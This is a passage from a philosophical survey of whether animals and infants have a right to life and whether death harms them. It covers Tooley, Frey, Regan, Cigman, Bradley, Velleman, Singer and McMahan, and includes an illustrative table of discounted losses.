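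Critics can accept his judgment about that pair of cases and still reject the principle. Smith exists and has a right to life in both versions, so Jones has a victim either way. When nobody injects a kitten, no one loses anything they were already going to have. The two sides disagree about whether an injected kitten loses something when it is killed. The example still challenges anyone who appeals to potential alone, because they must either protect injected kittens or explain why potential that comes from human genes matters more than potential that comes from an injection.

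Tooley thought that the age at which children acquire a self-concept made little practical difference. He suggested permitting infanticide for a period such as a week after birth, which psychologists could later adjust. *Beyond infanticide* collects developmental evidence that would make this period much longer. Children commonly recognise themselves in a mirror only at 18 to 24 months, and they do not see themselves as lasting across time and place until the age of three or four. Applied strictly, Tooley's requirement would therefore deny two-year-olds a serious right to life. The tests may underestimate children, though. In one study of toddlers aged 18 to 20 months, more than half of those from Germany, Greece and Costa Rica passed the mirror test, but only 4 percent of those from Cameroon did. This gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in whether the children have a self.

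Tooley did not think a being needs language to have concepts, so he could allow that adult cats and dogs might have a right to life. If they have an idea of themselves, he wrote, we may be "murdering innocent persons" when we kill them. Frey's argument, if it worked, would rule out that possibility.

### Frey's argument from language

Frey set out his argument most fully in *Interests and Rights* (1980). Humphreys (2011) explains in *Rights, interests and moral standing* that Frey was responding to the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who argued that whatever has interests has rights, and that animals have interests and therefore have rights. Frey disputed the claim that animals have interests.

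Frey began by separating two meanings of "interest". Something can be *in* a thing's interest, meaning good for it, as oil is good for a tractor. Nobody thinks tractors have rights, so interests of this kind are not enough for rights. The other meaning is *taking* an interest in something, or wanting it, and Frey argued that animals want nothing. He held that desires depend on beliefs, since someone who wants to own a Gutenberg Bible wants it because he believes his collection lacks one. To believe something, in Frey's view, is to hold that a sentence is true. To say that a cat believes the door is locked is to say that the cat holds the sentence "The door is locked" to be true, and Frey saw no reason to credit a cat with any attitude to sentences. Like Davidson, he also held that believing anything requires the concept of belief, and that this concept requires language.

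Frey explicitly applied this to human infants too. In a 1977 paper, he had already pointed out that the argument from marginal cases assumes that babies have rights, and said that this assumption was not obvious and needed a defence. Dale Jamieson and the philosopher Tom Regan answered that paper in *Animal Rights: A Reply to Frey*. Frey was willing to deny rights to both babies and animals, whereas most opponents of animal rights look for a way to grant them only to babies.

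Frey's argument resembles Tooley's but sets a much stricter requirement for having desires. Tooley says that a desire requires the concepts it involves, and that some beings without language have concepts. Frey says that every desire requires a belief and that every belief requires a sentence. So Frey must deny that a kitten can want anything, while Tooley can accept that it wants a pain to stop.

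### Replies to Frey

The claim that desires depend on beliefs is doubtful for the simplest desires. In *Do Animals have beliefs*, Stephen Stich sketched the everyday theory we use to explain what people and animals do. In that theory, an organism that has gone without food comes to want food, and organisms generally want to get away from what hurts them. Beliefs then help produce further desires. A hungry dog that believes there is a meaty bone somewhere will come to want to go there. The desire for the Gutenberg Bible also depends on beliefs, so it is a poor model for hunger, which a baby feels before it has any beliefs about where milk comes from.

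Frey had anticipated the suggestion that a dog might simply want a bone. He asked whether the dog is aware of wanting it. If it is not, he thought it made little sense to say that a creature with no conscious desires has a desire at all. If it is, he thought the dog must be conscious of itself, which he denied. But a dog could feel its hunger without thinking of the hunger as its own, just as Tooley's kitten wants a sensation to stop without thinking about whose sensation it is.

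The claim that belief requires the concept of belief has drawn the most criticism. DeGrazia pointed out in 1991 that a first-order belief, such as a belief about a door, does not seem to require a second-order belief about that belief. A two-year-old who looks for her shoes under the bed believes they are there, whether or not she has ever considered that she has beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies finds a related fault in Davidson's better-known version of the argument. Its premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through, so the conclusion does not follow. For example, perhaps any believer must be able to register surprise when things are not as it expected, as a dog can when it finds its bowl empty. It is much harder to think that one's earlier belief was false, and the need to be capable of surprise does not show that believers must be able to do this.

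It is also not clear that beliefs are about sentences. A French speaker and an English speaker can both believe that the door is locked without understanding any of the same sentences. If what they both believe is not a sentence, the cat's inability to understand sentences does not show that the cat cannot believe it too.

Regan's best reply was that if all beliefs required language, nobody could learn a first language. When someone holds up a ball and says "ball", a child can learn the word only by coming to believe that the sound refers to that object, and she does not yet have a language in which to believe it. DeGrazia argued similarly that the human species could hardly have developed language without having some beliefs first. Frey could say that a child's first words are trained responses, and that she has beliefs only once she has enough language to express them. But he would then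 have to explain why accumulating trained responses produces beliefs in a child and not in a parrot.

The best argument left on Frey's side is that we cannot pin down what an animal believes. Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up the oak where the cat seems to have gone. Suppose this oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Nothing the dog does seems to show whether it believes that the cat went up the oak, up the oldest tree, or up that big thing there, and it is doubtful that a dog has the concept of an oak or of age. Stich also came to doubt that we can say exactly what an animal believes. But this shows at most that our words fit a dog's beliefs badly. The dog expects the cat to be up there and not behind the shed, and that is enough to explain why it stays by the tree.

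If the replies succeed, they refute Frey's argument but not Tooley's. Even if a cow can want hay without language, it may be unable to want to go on existing without an idea of itself as something that exists.

### Whether Frey changed his view

In a passage from *Interests and Rights* that the blogger KBJ (2008) reproduced in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering*, Frey wrote that animals can suffer, "which they could not unless they were conscious ..." He complained that Singer, Regan and others had misread him on this point. He thought animals lack the reflective awareness that lets us see our experiences and acts as our own.

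This concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Suffering seems to involve wanting it to stop. If it does, then animals that suffer have at least one desire, and Frey's conclusion that they have none is false. If it does not, then suffering can matter without any desire, and a being's lack of interests in Frey's sense is no reason to ignore its pain. The question of whether suffering involves desire arose again in 1999, when Peter Carruthers made desire the basis of harm.

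Frey took the second option. In *Moral Standing, The Value of Lives, and Speciesism* (1988), he wrote that he had never denied in his work that animals count morally. He said they do not need interests, beliefs, language or a sense of their own future to suffer, and that as a utilitarian he takes their suffering into account. So the requirement he defended in 1980 was never a condition for pain to matter, although readers have often taken it for one.

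By then his argument was about the value of lives. In a paper on autonomy from the late 1980s, he argued that normal adult humans can make something of their lives in a way that animals cannot. Comstock (1992), in *The Moral Irrelevance of Autonomy*, took him to mean that animals have no moral standing, which is hard to reconcile with the 1988 statement. Comstock's main objection does not depend on this misreading. Frey's autonomous person is free from interference, controls lesser impulses for the sake of greater ones, and chooses a plan of life. Comstock describes Carrie, a school secretary and mother of six who has never chosen a plan of life and does not wish that she had. She comforts lost kindergartners and settles quarrels among the teachers, and her life seems excellent. If a good human life does not require autonomy, it is unclear why lacking it should count so heavily against the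 value of an animal's life. Frey could reply that Carrie's life is rich in other ways, and he later used richness to measure the value of lives.

Frey (1997), in *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, argued that the value of a life depends on its quality, and its quality on its richness. He concluded that researchers who experiment on animals with a higher quality of life should, to be consistent, choose humans with a lower one instead. In Animals Voice's *Remarks delivered at the memorial service for Ray Frey*, a friend who had often debated him recalled that researchers had hoped Frey would be their philosophical champion until he told them this.

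Frey's chapter in *Applied Ethics in Animal Research*, edited by Gluck, DiPasquale and Orlans (2002), goes further in crediting animals with minds. He says that cats and dogs can suffer immensely, that human and animal abilities form a continuum, and that chimpanzees are better able to direct their lives than people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease. His view of suffering stayed the same throughout, but his claim about chimpanzees does not fit his 1980 claim that animals have no desires, because it is difficult to see how an animal could direct its life without wanting anything.

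### Regan's subjects-of-a-life

Regan wanted animals to have rights as strong as ours, and he thought that the capacity for pleasure and pain alone was not enough to ground them. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that every *subject-of-a-life* has a right to respectful treatment. In his preface to the 2004 edition, he explains that these are individuals with a unified mental life. They perceive, have beliefs and desires, remember, look ahead and act on purpose, and what happens to them matters to them. He was confident that this is true of mentally normal mammals aged a year or more. He limited his claim to them because they were the least disputable case, and he later argued that birds also qualify and that fish may.

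Regan had to answer Frey because, if animals had no beliefs or desires, none of them would be subjects-of-a-life, however much they could suffer.

Regan's subject-of-a-life criterion requires more than sentience but less than Tooley's requirement. A creature that felt one pain after another, with no memory or expectation to connect them, would be sentient but would not be a subject-of-a-life. A cow that remembers where the gate is and expects hay on the other side has the kind of mental life Regan describes, even if it never thinks of itself as a single subject of all its experiences. The difference between the two requirements may be small, however. Gluck and DiPasquale, in their introduction to the 2002 collection, report that Regan believed most animals have some sense of themselves as existing through time. If a cow that expects hay for itself already has a simple form of that sense,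 it might meet Tooley's requirement too.

A bigger difference is that Tooley states a necessary condition and Regan only a sufficient one, so a being that is not a subject-of-a-life might still have rights on some other basis. Newborns, including kittens, are well below Regan's line of one year, so his theory neither excludes them nor clearly protects them. He recommended giving human infants the benefit of the doubt and treating them as if they had rights.

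Regan argues that all subjects-of-a-life have equal *inherent value*, and that nobody may harm one of them merely because the combined benefits to others outweigh the harm. Kant said something similar of rational beings, but Regan extends it to those who cannot reason about morality. He concludes that we should abolish the use of animals for food, fashion and research rather than merely make it kinder.

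Frey objected that Regan never says what inherent value is or how to recognise it. He suspected it was a secular substitute for the old belief that all human lives are equal in the eyes of God. He also pointed to human lives so bad that we would not wish them on our worst enemies, and denied that they are as valuable as others. Regan replied that Frey had confused how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it. A man in the last stages of dementia may have a much worse life than his doctor, but it does not follow that the doctor may use him. This answers Frey's point about bad lives, but does not explain what inherent value is or how to recognise it. Regan defended inherent value by arguing that a theory that includes it fits our considered moral judgments better than its rivals do. That argument has little force for someone like Frey, who was willing to give up those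 judgments.

It is also unclear what memory and expectation add to the wrongness of causing pain. Burning a week-old kitten seems wrong even if we don't know whether it remembers yesterday. These capacities seem more relevant to killing, because death cuts off the plans and expectations of a being that looks ahead. Regan himself accepted that the survivors in an overcrowded lifeboat may throw a dog overboard to save a human being. He thought that the dog and the human have equal inherent value, but that the human would lose more by dying.

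## From 1973: whether death harms a being with no concept of death

Regan said that a dog thrown out of a lifeboat would lose less than a human being would, but he assumed that the dog would lose something. According to Dorf on Law's *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience* (2016), he flatly rejected the idea that death does animals no harm, because even an animal that dies without suffering loses the rest of its life. Several philosophers have disagreed, arguing that an animal has nothing to lose by dying if it cannot understand death or think about its own future. These philosophers were asking whether death is bad for the one who dies, whereas Tooley had asked whether killing violates a right.

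The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is bad for nobody, because once it comes there is no one left for it to be bad for. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, contrasts this with the view that life is all we have and losing it is the greatest loss there can be. The standard defense of the second view is the *deprivation account*, on which death is bad for someone when it makes their whole life less good than it would otherwise have been. Fuller (2022), in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?*, shows the appeal of this account with a case in which someone painlessly kills your friend in his sleep. Your friend never finds out, yet something very bad has happened to him, and the obvious explanation is that he has lost years he would have enjoyed.

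A cow killed in its sleep may also lose years it would have enjoyed. So anyone who thinks death harms your friend but not the cow must either add a condition to the deprivation account or explain why it does not apply to cows.

### Desires that give a reason to live

The most popular further condition comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*. Williams noticed that some of our desires depend on our being alive. For example, a bedridden woman who is tired of living may want someone to bring her painkillers, but only if she is still alive to need them. Dying in the night would not frustrate this desire, so it gives her no reason to survive until morning.

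Suppose instead that she wants to finish the novel she is writing. If she dies in the night, that desire will go unfulfilled. Williams called a desire like this a *categorical desire*, one that does not depend on being alive and so can give a reason to go on living. He argued that most of us must have some. Someone who foresees great suffering may wonder whether to kill herself, and if she decides to live, she does so because of something she wants. That desire cannot depend on her being alive, because she was deciding whether to stay alive.

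On this view, death is bad for the novelist because it keeps her from getting what she most wants. The view also suggests that a being with no categorical desires loses nothing by dying.

### Cigman's requirement

In 1981 Ruth Cigman used Williams's idea to argue that death is no misfortune for other animals. Her argument, which Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, quotes in part, has roughly four steps:

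1. Death is a misfortune only for a being that can have categorical desires.
2. To have such desires, a being must understand death as closing a possible future for good, in a world that will carry on without it. Someone who believes in immortality also qualifies, provided that he has grasped this idea and rejected it.
3. Other animals do not understand death in this way.
4. So death is not a misfortune for other animals.

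The second step requires more than the minimal concept of death. A crow would have the minimal concept if it understood that a dead crow will never fly again, and whether any animal understands even that much is an empirical question. To meet Cigman's requirement, the crow would also have to apply this thought to itself and see its own death as the end of a future it might have had.

Cigman thought that we have no obligation to refrain from killing animals painlessly, but that "we have an obligation not to inflict gratuitous suffering on animals". Her position on cows is close to Tooley's on kittens. Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, finds it highly puzzling that so many people object strongly to cruelty but have no comparably strong objection to painless killing. Part of the puzzle is that if a cow's pain matters because it is bad for the cow, one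 would expect the pleasures it loses by dying to matter too.

It is not clear why Cigman thought that categorical desires require an understanding of death. She may have had in mind Williams's example of a person deciding whether to kill herself, who must know what death is. But a desire can be strong enough to settle whether to go on living even in someone who has never considered the question. A four-year-old who badly wants to see the snow tomorrow has a desire that death would frustrate, whatever she thinks death is.

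### Belshaw's version

Belshaw, in *What is the Point of Wild Animals?* (2022), reaches much the same conclusion without making the harm of death depend on understanding it. He adds to the deprivation account because, on its own, it implies that the death of a healthy fetus is the worst of all, since a fetus has the most life ahead of it. He thinks we should also consider whether the one who dies wants that future. In his view, fetuses, young children and most animals do not, because wanting a future for oneself takes sophisticated thinking that only persons can do. He concludes that death is not bad for most animals, or at least not in a way that gives us a reason, for their sake, to prevent it. Elsewhere he says that we have reasons to reduce animals' pains and increase their pleasures while they live.

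Many people share Belshaw's judgment about the fetus, but they can hold it without making the harm of death depend on a desire for future life. They could say instead that a fetus loses less because it has only a weak connection to the adult it would become. Belshaw's reasoning also applies to the death of a three-year-old if young children have no desire for future life.

Some people cite migrating birds, or squirrels that hide nuts for the winter, as evidence that animals want to live on. Belshaw replies that a tree drops its leaves in winter and sends its roots towards water, yet nobody thinks it wants to survive. Unlike trees, squirrels have brains and can presumably want things, but a squirrel might want only to bury a nut, without thinking about winter. The same doubt applies to a story on the website of the animal rights group PETA about a cow that jumped a fence on its way to slaughter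 and ran a long way. Bradley thinks it reasonable to explain the escape by the cow's desire to live, but the cow may only have wanted to get away from something frightening.

Belshaw also argues that painless death is often *good* for wild animals. People can accept pain now for the sake of pleasure later, but a fox that gnaws off its leg to escape a trap is, he thinks, driven by present pain and fear, not by thoughts of the years ahead. On his view, since an animal has no conception of its life as a whole, we cannot say that its pleasures make up for its pains, and if any serious pain lies ahead it is better off dead. But this treats pain and pleasure unevenly, because a fox can no more conceive of next year's pains than of next year's pleasures. If its failure to look ahead stops future pleasures from counting in favour of its survival, it is hard to see why future pains should count against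 it.

### Bradley's argument about the cow

Ben Bradley grants his opponents a low estimate of what cows can think, and argues that death is sometimes bad for a cow anyway:

1. Death is bad for someone if it lowers their lifetime well-being, meaning how good their whole life is for them, and is not bad for them otherwise.
2. A cow's death sometimes lowers its lifetime well-being.
3. So death is sometimes bad for a cow.

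The first premise is the deprivation account. Bradley can support the second with only the common assumption that pleasure is one of the good things in life and pain one of the bad ones. A healthy young cow may have years ahead with more pleasure than pain, and death takes those years away. The word "sometimes" matters because a cow with an agonising and incurable disease might lose nothing worth having.

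Bradley's argument is only about harm. He points out that someone could accept his conclusion and still hold that cows have no moral status, in which case the harm would not count morally.

Cigman and Belshaw reject the first premise because they think losing a good future is not enough to make death a harm. Velleman (1991) argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a cow has no lifetime level of well-being for death to lower, which is a reason to reject the second premise.

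### What a cow wants

Against those who reject the first premise, Bradley first argues that cows have categorical desires, if they have any desires at all. Suppose a cow sees some grass and sets off to eat it, but a cannonball kills the cow on the way. The cow simply wanted the grass, and there is no reason to think its desire was conditional on its still being alive. Conditional desires are more complicated than unconditional ones, so people who think cows have simple minds should be especially reluctant to attribute conditional desires to them.

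This reply depends on how one reads Williams, though not on any theory of well-being. *Williams on immortality*, a set of Pomona College course notes, distinguishes desires that one can satisfy by getting rid of the desire from categorical desires, which one can satisfy only by achieving their aim. On that reading, it matters why the cow wants the grass. If it wants only to stop feeling hungry, death would satisfy that desire as well as grass would, because death also ends hunger.

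Bradley answers this when he discusses the bedridden woman. He thinks her death seems no misfortune because she wants the painkillers only as a means. She wants to be free of pain for its own sake, and dying achieves that too. A cow, he says, wants the grass, the eating or the taste for its own sake. That is plausible and could be checked. A cow that kept picking out clover after eating its fill would support his claim.

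Suppose, however, that all of a cow's desires really are conditional on its being alive. Bradley argues that death could still be bad for it, even if well-being consists entirely in getting what one wants. If you want soup tonight provided that you are hungry, and you turn out not to be hungry, your desire is cancelled, as if you had never had it, so going without soup does not frustrate it. Death would cancel the cow's desire for hay in the same way. But if the cow would otherwise have eaten the hay, it has missed a satisfaction, which is a loss, even if a smaller one than having the desire frustrated.

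A similar point applies to desires that do not exist yet. If the bedridden woman would have found new interests within a few days and enjoyed pursuing them, it seems a misfortune that she died first. Belshaw is "not sure" about a similar case. But if future satisfactions count, a cow's death can be bad even if the cow has no particular desire when it dies.

Both replies assume a desire theory on which satisfying a desire adds something good to a life. Philosophy, et cetera's *Can Death Harm Non-Persons?* (2009) considers a different kind, on which thwarting a being's preferences harms it but preventing it from forming and satisfying new ones does not. On that theory, the cow would lose nothing by having a desire cancelled. This is the best position for defending Cigman's conclusion, but it is hard to combine with her view of cruelty. The same post concedes that pain is obviously bad even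 for animals too simple to have preferences in the full sense, and that pleasure is presumably good for them. If pleasure is good for an animal, it is unclear why taking away its future pleasures would not harm it.

The post therefore considers another argument, that an animal's mind is so weakly connected over time that its future pleasures would in effect belong to a different animal. Bradley finds this very implausible for cows, since they do things that take time to finish. His conclusion is compatible with the more moderate claim that weak connections over time make the loss smaller.

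Singer gives extra weight to the lives of self-aware beings because they can have preferences about their future and so have more to lose. Bradley agrees that this follows if well-being depends on preferences and cows have none about the future. He doubts that they have none, because a cow that walks to a hill to eat grass seems to want something that has not happened yet. Cows probably have fewer such desires than we do, since they do not make long-term plans such as saving for retirement. That would make a cow's death less bad than a typical human death, but it could still be very bad for the cow.

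### Harms that the victim cannot understand

Toddlers pose a more direct problem for Cigman, on any theory of well-being. A toddler does not understand death as the permanent closing of a possible future. If death is bad only for those who understand it this way, the death of a healthy two-year-old is not bad for the child. DeGrazia raised this objection in 1996, and Bradley treats it as fatal.

Cigman could say that a newborn's death is terrible for the parents, but much of their grief is over what the child has lost. The objection is also a more serious problem for her than a similar one is for Tooley. He can say that a newborn who dies has lost something, but she cannot, because her argument is about the loss itself.

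Bradley thinks Cigman's mistake is general, because something can be bad for someone who cannot see why it is bad. Lead in the water supply is bad for a baby who has no idea what lead is, and a child can have a reason to live without understanding that it is one. A defender of Cigman might answer that lead harms the baby by causing illnesses that it will later feel, whereas death causes no later feelings. But this is Epicurus's argument again, and it would also imply that death was no misfortune for the friend who died in his sleep, which Cigman did not want to say.

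Cigman's allowance for believers in immortality raises another problem. Suppose there is an afterlife. An atheist meets her requirement by believing something false, while a devout villager who has never considered that death might be the end does not meet it. Cigman might reply that a person must see death as a radical change, whatever they think comes next. Bradley then imagines two people who are both wrong about death. Ann believes it is a radical passage into an afterlife, and Beth believes it is no great change at all. It is hard to believe that Ann's death is bad for her and Beth's is not, merely because they made different mistakes.

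### Velleman on lives and moments

Velleman's argument starts from a claim about people's lives, not about understanding death. He compares two lives with equally good and bad moments in a different order. One rises from deprivation through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other slides from a blissful childhood and early triumphs into misery. Most people would say the first life is better. Velleman concludes that the value of a life depends on the story its moments make up, not just on their sum. He thinks, for example, that it is better to save a troubled marriage than to give it up for a happy second one, even if every day would be equally good either way. So a person can fare well or badly both at a moment and over a lifetime.

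Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care whether it has one good day or two. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a being that is unable to care about it. He concludes that a cow can have good and bad moments, but no sequence of them can be good or bad for it, because they do not add up to anything, "not even to zero".

On this view, Epicurus's argument that death does not harm the one who dies applies to cows but not to people. A dead cow is not badly off at any moment, and its life has no total well-being for death to reduce, so death cannot harm it. Death can harm a person because she can care about the story of her life, which an early death can spoil.

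Velleman holds that death can harm only a being with the self-concept that Tooley required for a right. Fuller notes that Belshaw and Velleman both conclude that death can be bad only for someone who is a person just before dying, able to reason and aware of themselves over time. Velleman says he is not assuming a desire theory. He thinks that what is good for a creature must depend in some way on its point of view, and that a cow's point of view does not include stretches of time.

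Bradley objects by comparing two futures for the same cow, one in which someone tortures it constantly until it dies and one in which it is happy and free. If Velleman is right, the second future has better moments but is no better for the cow overall, which Bradley says cannot be right.

Velleman could try to soften this result by replying that every moment of torture is bad for the cow when it happens, so there is always a reason to stop, even without a lifetime total. But this reply works only when one future is better at every moment. Suppose a vet can spare a cow months of pain by lancing an abscess, which will hurt for a minute. The cow will be worse off during that minute and better off afterwards. If the cow's well-being at different moments cannot be combined, the vet cannot say that the treatment is better for the cow overall, though it obviously is.

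Bradley's own solution is to weaken the principle. Some things get their value from their parts. A school class's happiness is good because each pupil's happiness is good, even if no pupil cares whether the class as a whole is happy. Other things, such as a story of struggle and redemption, have a value that their parts do not have separately. Perhaps a being must be able to care about its whole life for that life to have the second kind of value, but its good days can add up without this ability. So a cow's life may have no value as a story, but it can still contain a larger or smaller amount of good for the cow.

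Velleman had considered a principle like this and called it unstable. Anyone who adds up a cow's good days has to decide how they combine, for example whether a second good day is worth as much as the first, and nothing in the cow's point of view settles that. Velleman is probably right that there is no exact answer. But Bradley needs only the claim that a long run of good days is better for a cow than a short one, and most ways of combining the days support that claim. Averaging them does not, but few of us would accept averaging for our own lives. Bradley's answer also holds on any theory of well-being that counts a cow's good moments as good for it, as Velleman's does.

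### Whether lost well-being is the only harm

Story (2023), in *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, agrees with Bradley that death can be bad for cattle but thinks Bradley's first premise is incomplete. Story argues that close human relationships are valuable for their own sake and that death is bad for us partly because it destroys them. He thinks cattle probably have relationships similar enough for the same to be true of them.

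This harm does not depend on what would have happened otherwise. Story imagines a troublemaker who smashes John's precious vase an hour before someone else would have. John is hardly worse off than he would have been, yet losing the vase is still bad for him. Suppose a farmer kills a cow an hour before lightning would have killed it. The cow has lost only an hour of life, so on the deprivation account its death is barely bad for it. On Story's view, the farmer has also destroyed the cow's relationships with the rest of the herd.

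Story has to show more than Bradley does. Most people will grant that cows enjoy company, but they could still say that company matters to cows only because they enjoy it. Death would then deprive a cow of the future pleasures of companionship, which Bradley's premise already covers. If Story is right that the relationships matter in themselves, death can harm a cow in a further way. This harm doesn't require a concept of death either, since two cows can be attached to each other without knowing that the attachment will end.

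## From 1979: how much death takes from a being with little sense of its future

Cigman and Velleman thought that a being without certain ideas loses nothing by dying. A more moderate view is that death still harms a being with a weak grasp of the future, but matters less, and that this weak grasp doesn't affect whether the being's pain counts. Peter Singer began this line of argument in 1979, in the first edition of his textbook *Practical Ethics*, by asking whether creating a new animal could make up for killing an existing one.

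### Persons and replaceable animals

*Taking Life*, a chapter in the book's third edition (Singer, 2011), starts from the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen's remark that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Stephen meant that hardly any pigs would exist if nobody ate them. Killing a pig ends one pleasant life, but the demand for its meat brings another pig into existence. If the new pig enjoys its life as much as the dead pig would have, the world contains no less pleasure than before. Singer calls this the *replaceability argument*.

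Whether a utilitarian should accept the argument depends on whose good counts. On the *total view*, we should produce as much well-being as possible, even by creating beings who would not otherwise exist. On the *prior existence view*, we should consider only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The argument works only on the total view, because the second pig exists only if someone kills the first.

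Singer accepts the argument for some beings and rejects it for others. A *person*, in his sense, is rational and self-aware, and can want to go on living. A merely conscious being has experiences and immediate wants but no preferences about its future, so killing it painlessly frustrates none of its preferences. Singer imagines such animals falling asleep with no expectations for the next day, then waking with no knowledge that they existed the day before. He argues that if someone killed them in their sleep and created others in their place, it would make no difference from the animals' own perspective.

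But different animals get the next day's pleasures. On the deprivation account, the sleeping animals lose those pleasures, and giving them to other animals does not make up for the loss. Singer can reply that only the total matters for animals like these, but the example of the sleepers supports that claim only if one already accepts it.

Singer thinks the pain of replaceable beings counts as much as anyone's, so the argument cannot justify factory farms, where their lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit. He insists that the argument also applies to humans at the same mental level. Suppose parents could have a clone of their child grown as an organ donor, altered so that its mind never developed beyond an infant's, and kept happy until someone painlessly killed it. Without the demand for organs, the clone would never have lived. Singer thinks it is hard to defend eating happy pigs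 on Stephen's grounds without also defending this practice.

### Hart's objection

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in a review of the first edition that Singer could not protect persons in this way. Singer was then a preference utilitarian, who held that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences created to replace that desire can't outweigh it too.

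Singer answered that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it to cancelling that debit. A new person's satisfied preferences therefore only bring the ledger back to zero, and cannot make up for a desire to live that the killing has frustrated.

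This *debit view*, however, seems to make having children wrong. Everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, so even a very happy life leaves a small debit. Singer thought it obvious that a universe full of flourishing people would be better than one with no sentient life. He explained why by adding a kind of value that does not depend on preferences, which might include pleasure, love and knowledge.

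The American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that this addition leaves Singer with a dilemma. If the added value can outweigh frustrated preferences, having children is permissible, but enough happy new lives could also outweigh one person's desire to live. If it cannot, persons are safe from replacement, but having children is wrong again. Singer had already accepted part of the first result in a published exchange about his chapter, where he allowed that his argument does not rule out killing one being to replace it with another whose life would be *much* better. McMahan proposes giving up utilitarianism and accepting moral constraints against killing persons that do not depend on the total good.

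McMahan also rejects one of Singer's arguments for replaceability, which compares two women. One is pregnant and could take a pill to cure a defect in the fetus. The other could avoid the same defect by waiting three months to conceive, but she would then have a different child. Many people think refusing the pill and refusing to wait are equally wrong. Singer infers that we must give weight to the good of beings who exist only if we create them. McMahan replies that each woman will have one child whatever she decides, whereas replacing an animal means creating one instead of none. He compares saving a 20-year-old who would then live to 80 with creating someone who would live to 60. Each adds sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each.

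### How Singer changed his view

Singer revised the theory in each later edition. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), he had tentatively suggested applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior existence view to self-conscious ones, but he dropped this suggestion in the second edition. By 1985 he had also accepted that newborn humans are replaceable. McMahan says this claim made him notorious.

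In the third edition, Singer stopped drawing a sharp line between beings that anticipate the future and beings that do not. The philosopher Lori Gruen argued against such a line in the exchange about his chapter. A chicken picks a spot for its nest and gathers material, and it can finish the nest only if it stays alive. Gruen concluded that the chicken has an interest in living, even without the concepts of life and death. Singer agreed that painlessly killing an animal with this kind of anticipation is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future. Most farm animals probably have this kind of anticipation, so his revised view would justify killing and replacing them in far fewer cases than the 1979 argument seemed to.

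Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. He had once objected that this theory makes persons replaceable. McMahan describes Singer's later discussion of the problem, in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, as brief and inconclusive. McMahan thinks Singer's change of view makes little difference, because any utilitarian who counts the good of newly created beings will have trouble explaining why persons are irreplaceable.

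### McMahan's discount

McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, explains the harm of death without relying on the victim's preferences. He starts from the deprivation account but, like Belshaw, rejects its implication that the earliest death is the worst.

McMahan's solution is the *time-relative interest account*. The strength of one's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and on how strongly one's mind is now connected to that of the future self who will enjoy it. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* gives examples of these connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, satisfying a desire formed earlier, or keeping a belief or character trait over time. McMahan also counts the continuation of the same conscious mind. If you knew that someone would erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while you remained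 conscious, and then torture you, it would still be rational to fear the torture. But he thinks this continuity alone gives one little or no reason to care about benefits in the distant future.

None of these connections requires a self-concept, so a being that fails Tooley's test for a right to life can still have an interest in living, though perhaps a weak one.

### A worked example

McMahan does not say how to combine the two factors. The simplest way is to multiply them. All the numbers in the table below are invented. A good year is worth 10 units to a human and 5 to a cow, and connection runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

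| Who dies | Future good lost (plain deprivation account) | Connection to that future | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 30 | 50 years × 10 = 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Cow aged 3 | 20 years × 5 = 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Newborn human | 80 years × 10 = 800 | 0.02 | 16 |

The woman's death is five times as bad as the cow's on the plain deprivation account, and forty times as bad with the discount. The discount matters even when the two lose the same amount. If the woman had only ten good years left, she and the cow would each lose 100 units, so the plain account would make their deaths equally bad. With the discount, her loss would count as 80 units and the cow's as 10.

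The newborn's death is the worst of the three on the plain account. The discount reduces the newborn's loss to 16, one twenty-fifth of the woman's and not much more than the cow's. If the newborn's connection were 0.01 instead of 0.02, its loss would be 8, less than the cow's. Many people who agree that the woman's death is worse than the newborn's will not accept that the newborn's is about as bad as a cow's.

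McMahan thinks moral status also depends on mental capacities, so he cannot protect newborns by giving them a higher moral status than cows. He accepts that newborns are in principle replaceable, for example when a baby has an incurable condition that will make its life short and of poor quality, and its parents could have a healthier child only if the baby died. Unlike Singer, he holds that killing the baby frustrates an interest of its own, however weak. That gives a stronger reason against killing it than the loss of the same amount of happiness from the world would.

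The sum measures how much someone loses by dying, which is only part of what can make killing wrong. A man who will spend today in bed and die tomorrow would lose almost nothing by dying now. McMahan thinks killing him is still seriously wrong, because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. This reason does not apply to a newborn, who is not autonomous.

Estimates of how much good death takes away can also be misleading. Solis, in *How Much Does Slaughter Harm Humanely Raised Animals?*, imagines Annie, a cow killed on a humane farm. If she had not been slaughtered that morning, she would most likely have been slaughtered after a short delay or escaped into the wild, where a domesticated cow would probably fare badly. On the deprivation account, Annie therefore lost very little, however rich her mind was. Solis finds this hard to believe and takes it as a reason to look for a better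 account. The result is especially odd because it makes slaughter less harmful when the farmer is determined to try again the next day.

### Pain and happiness in the distant future

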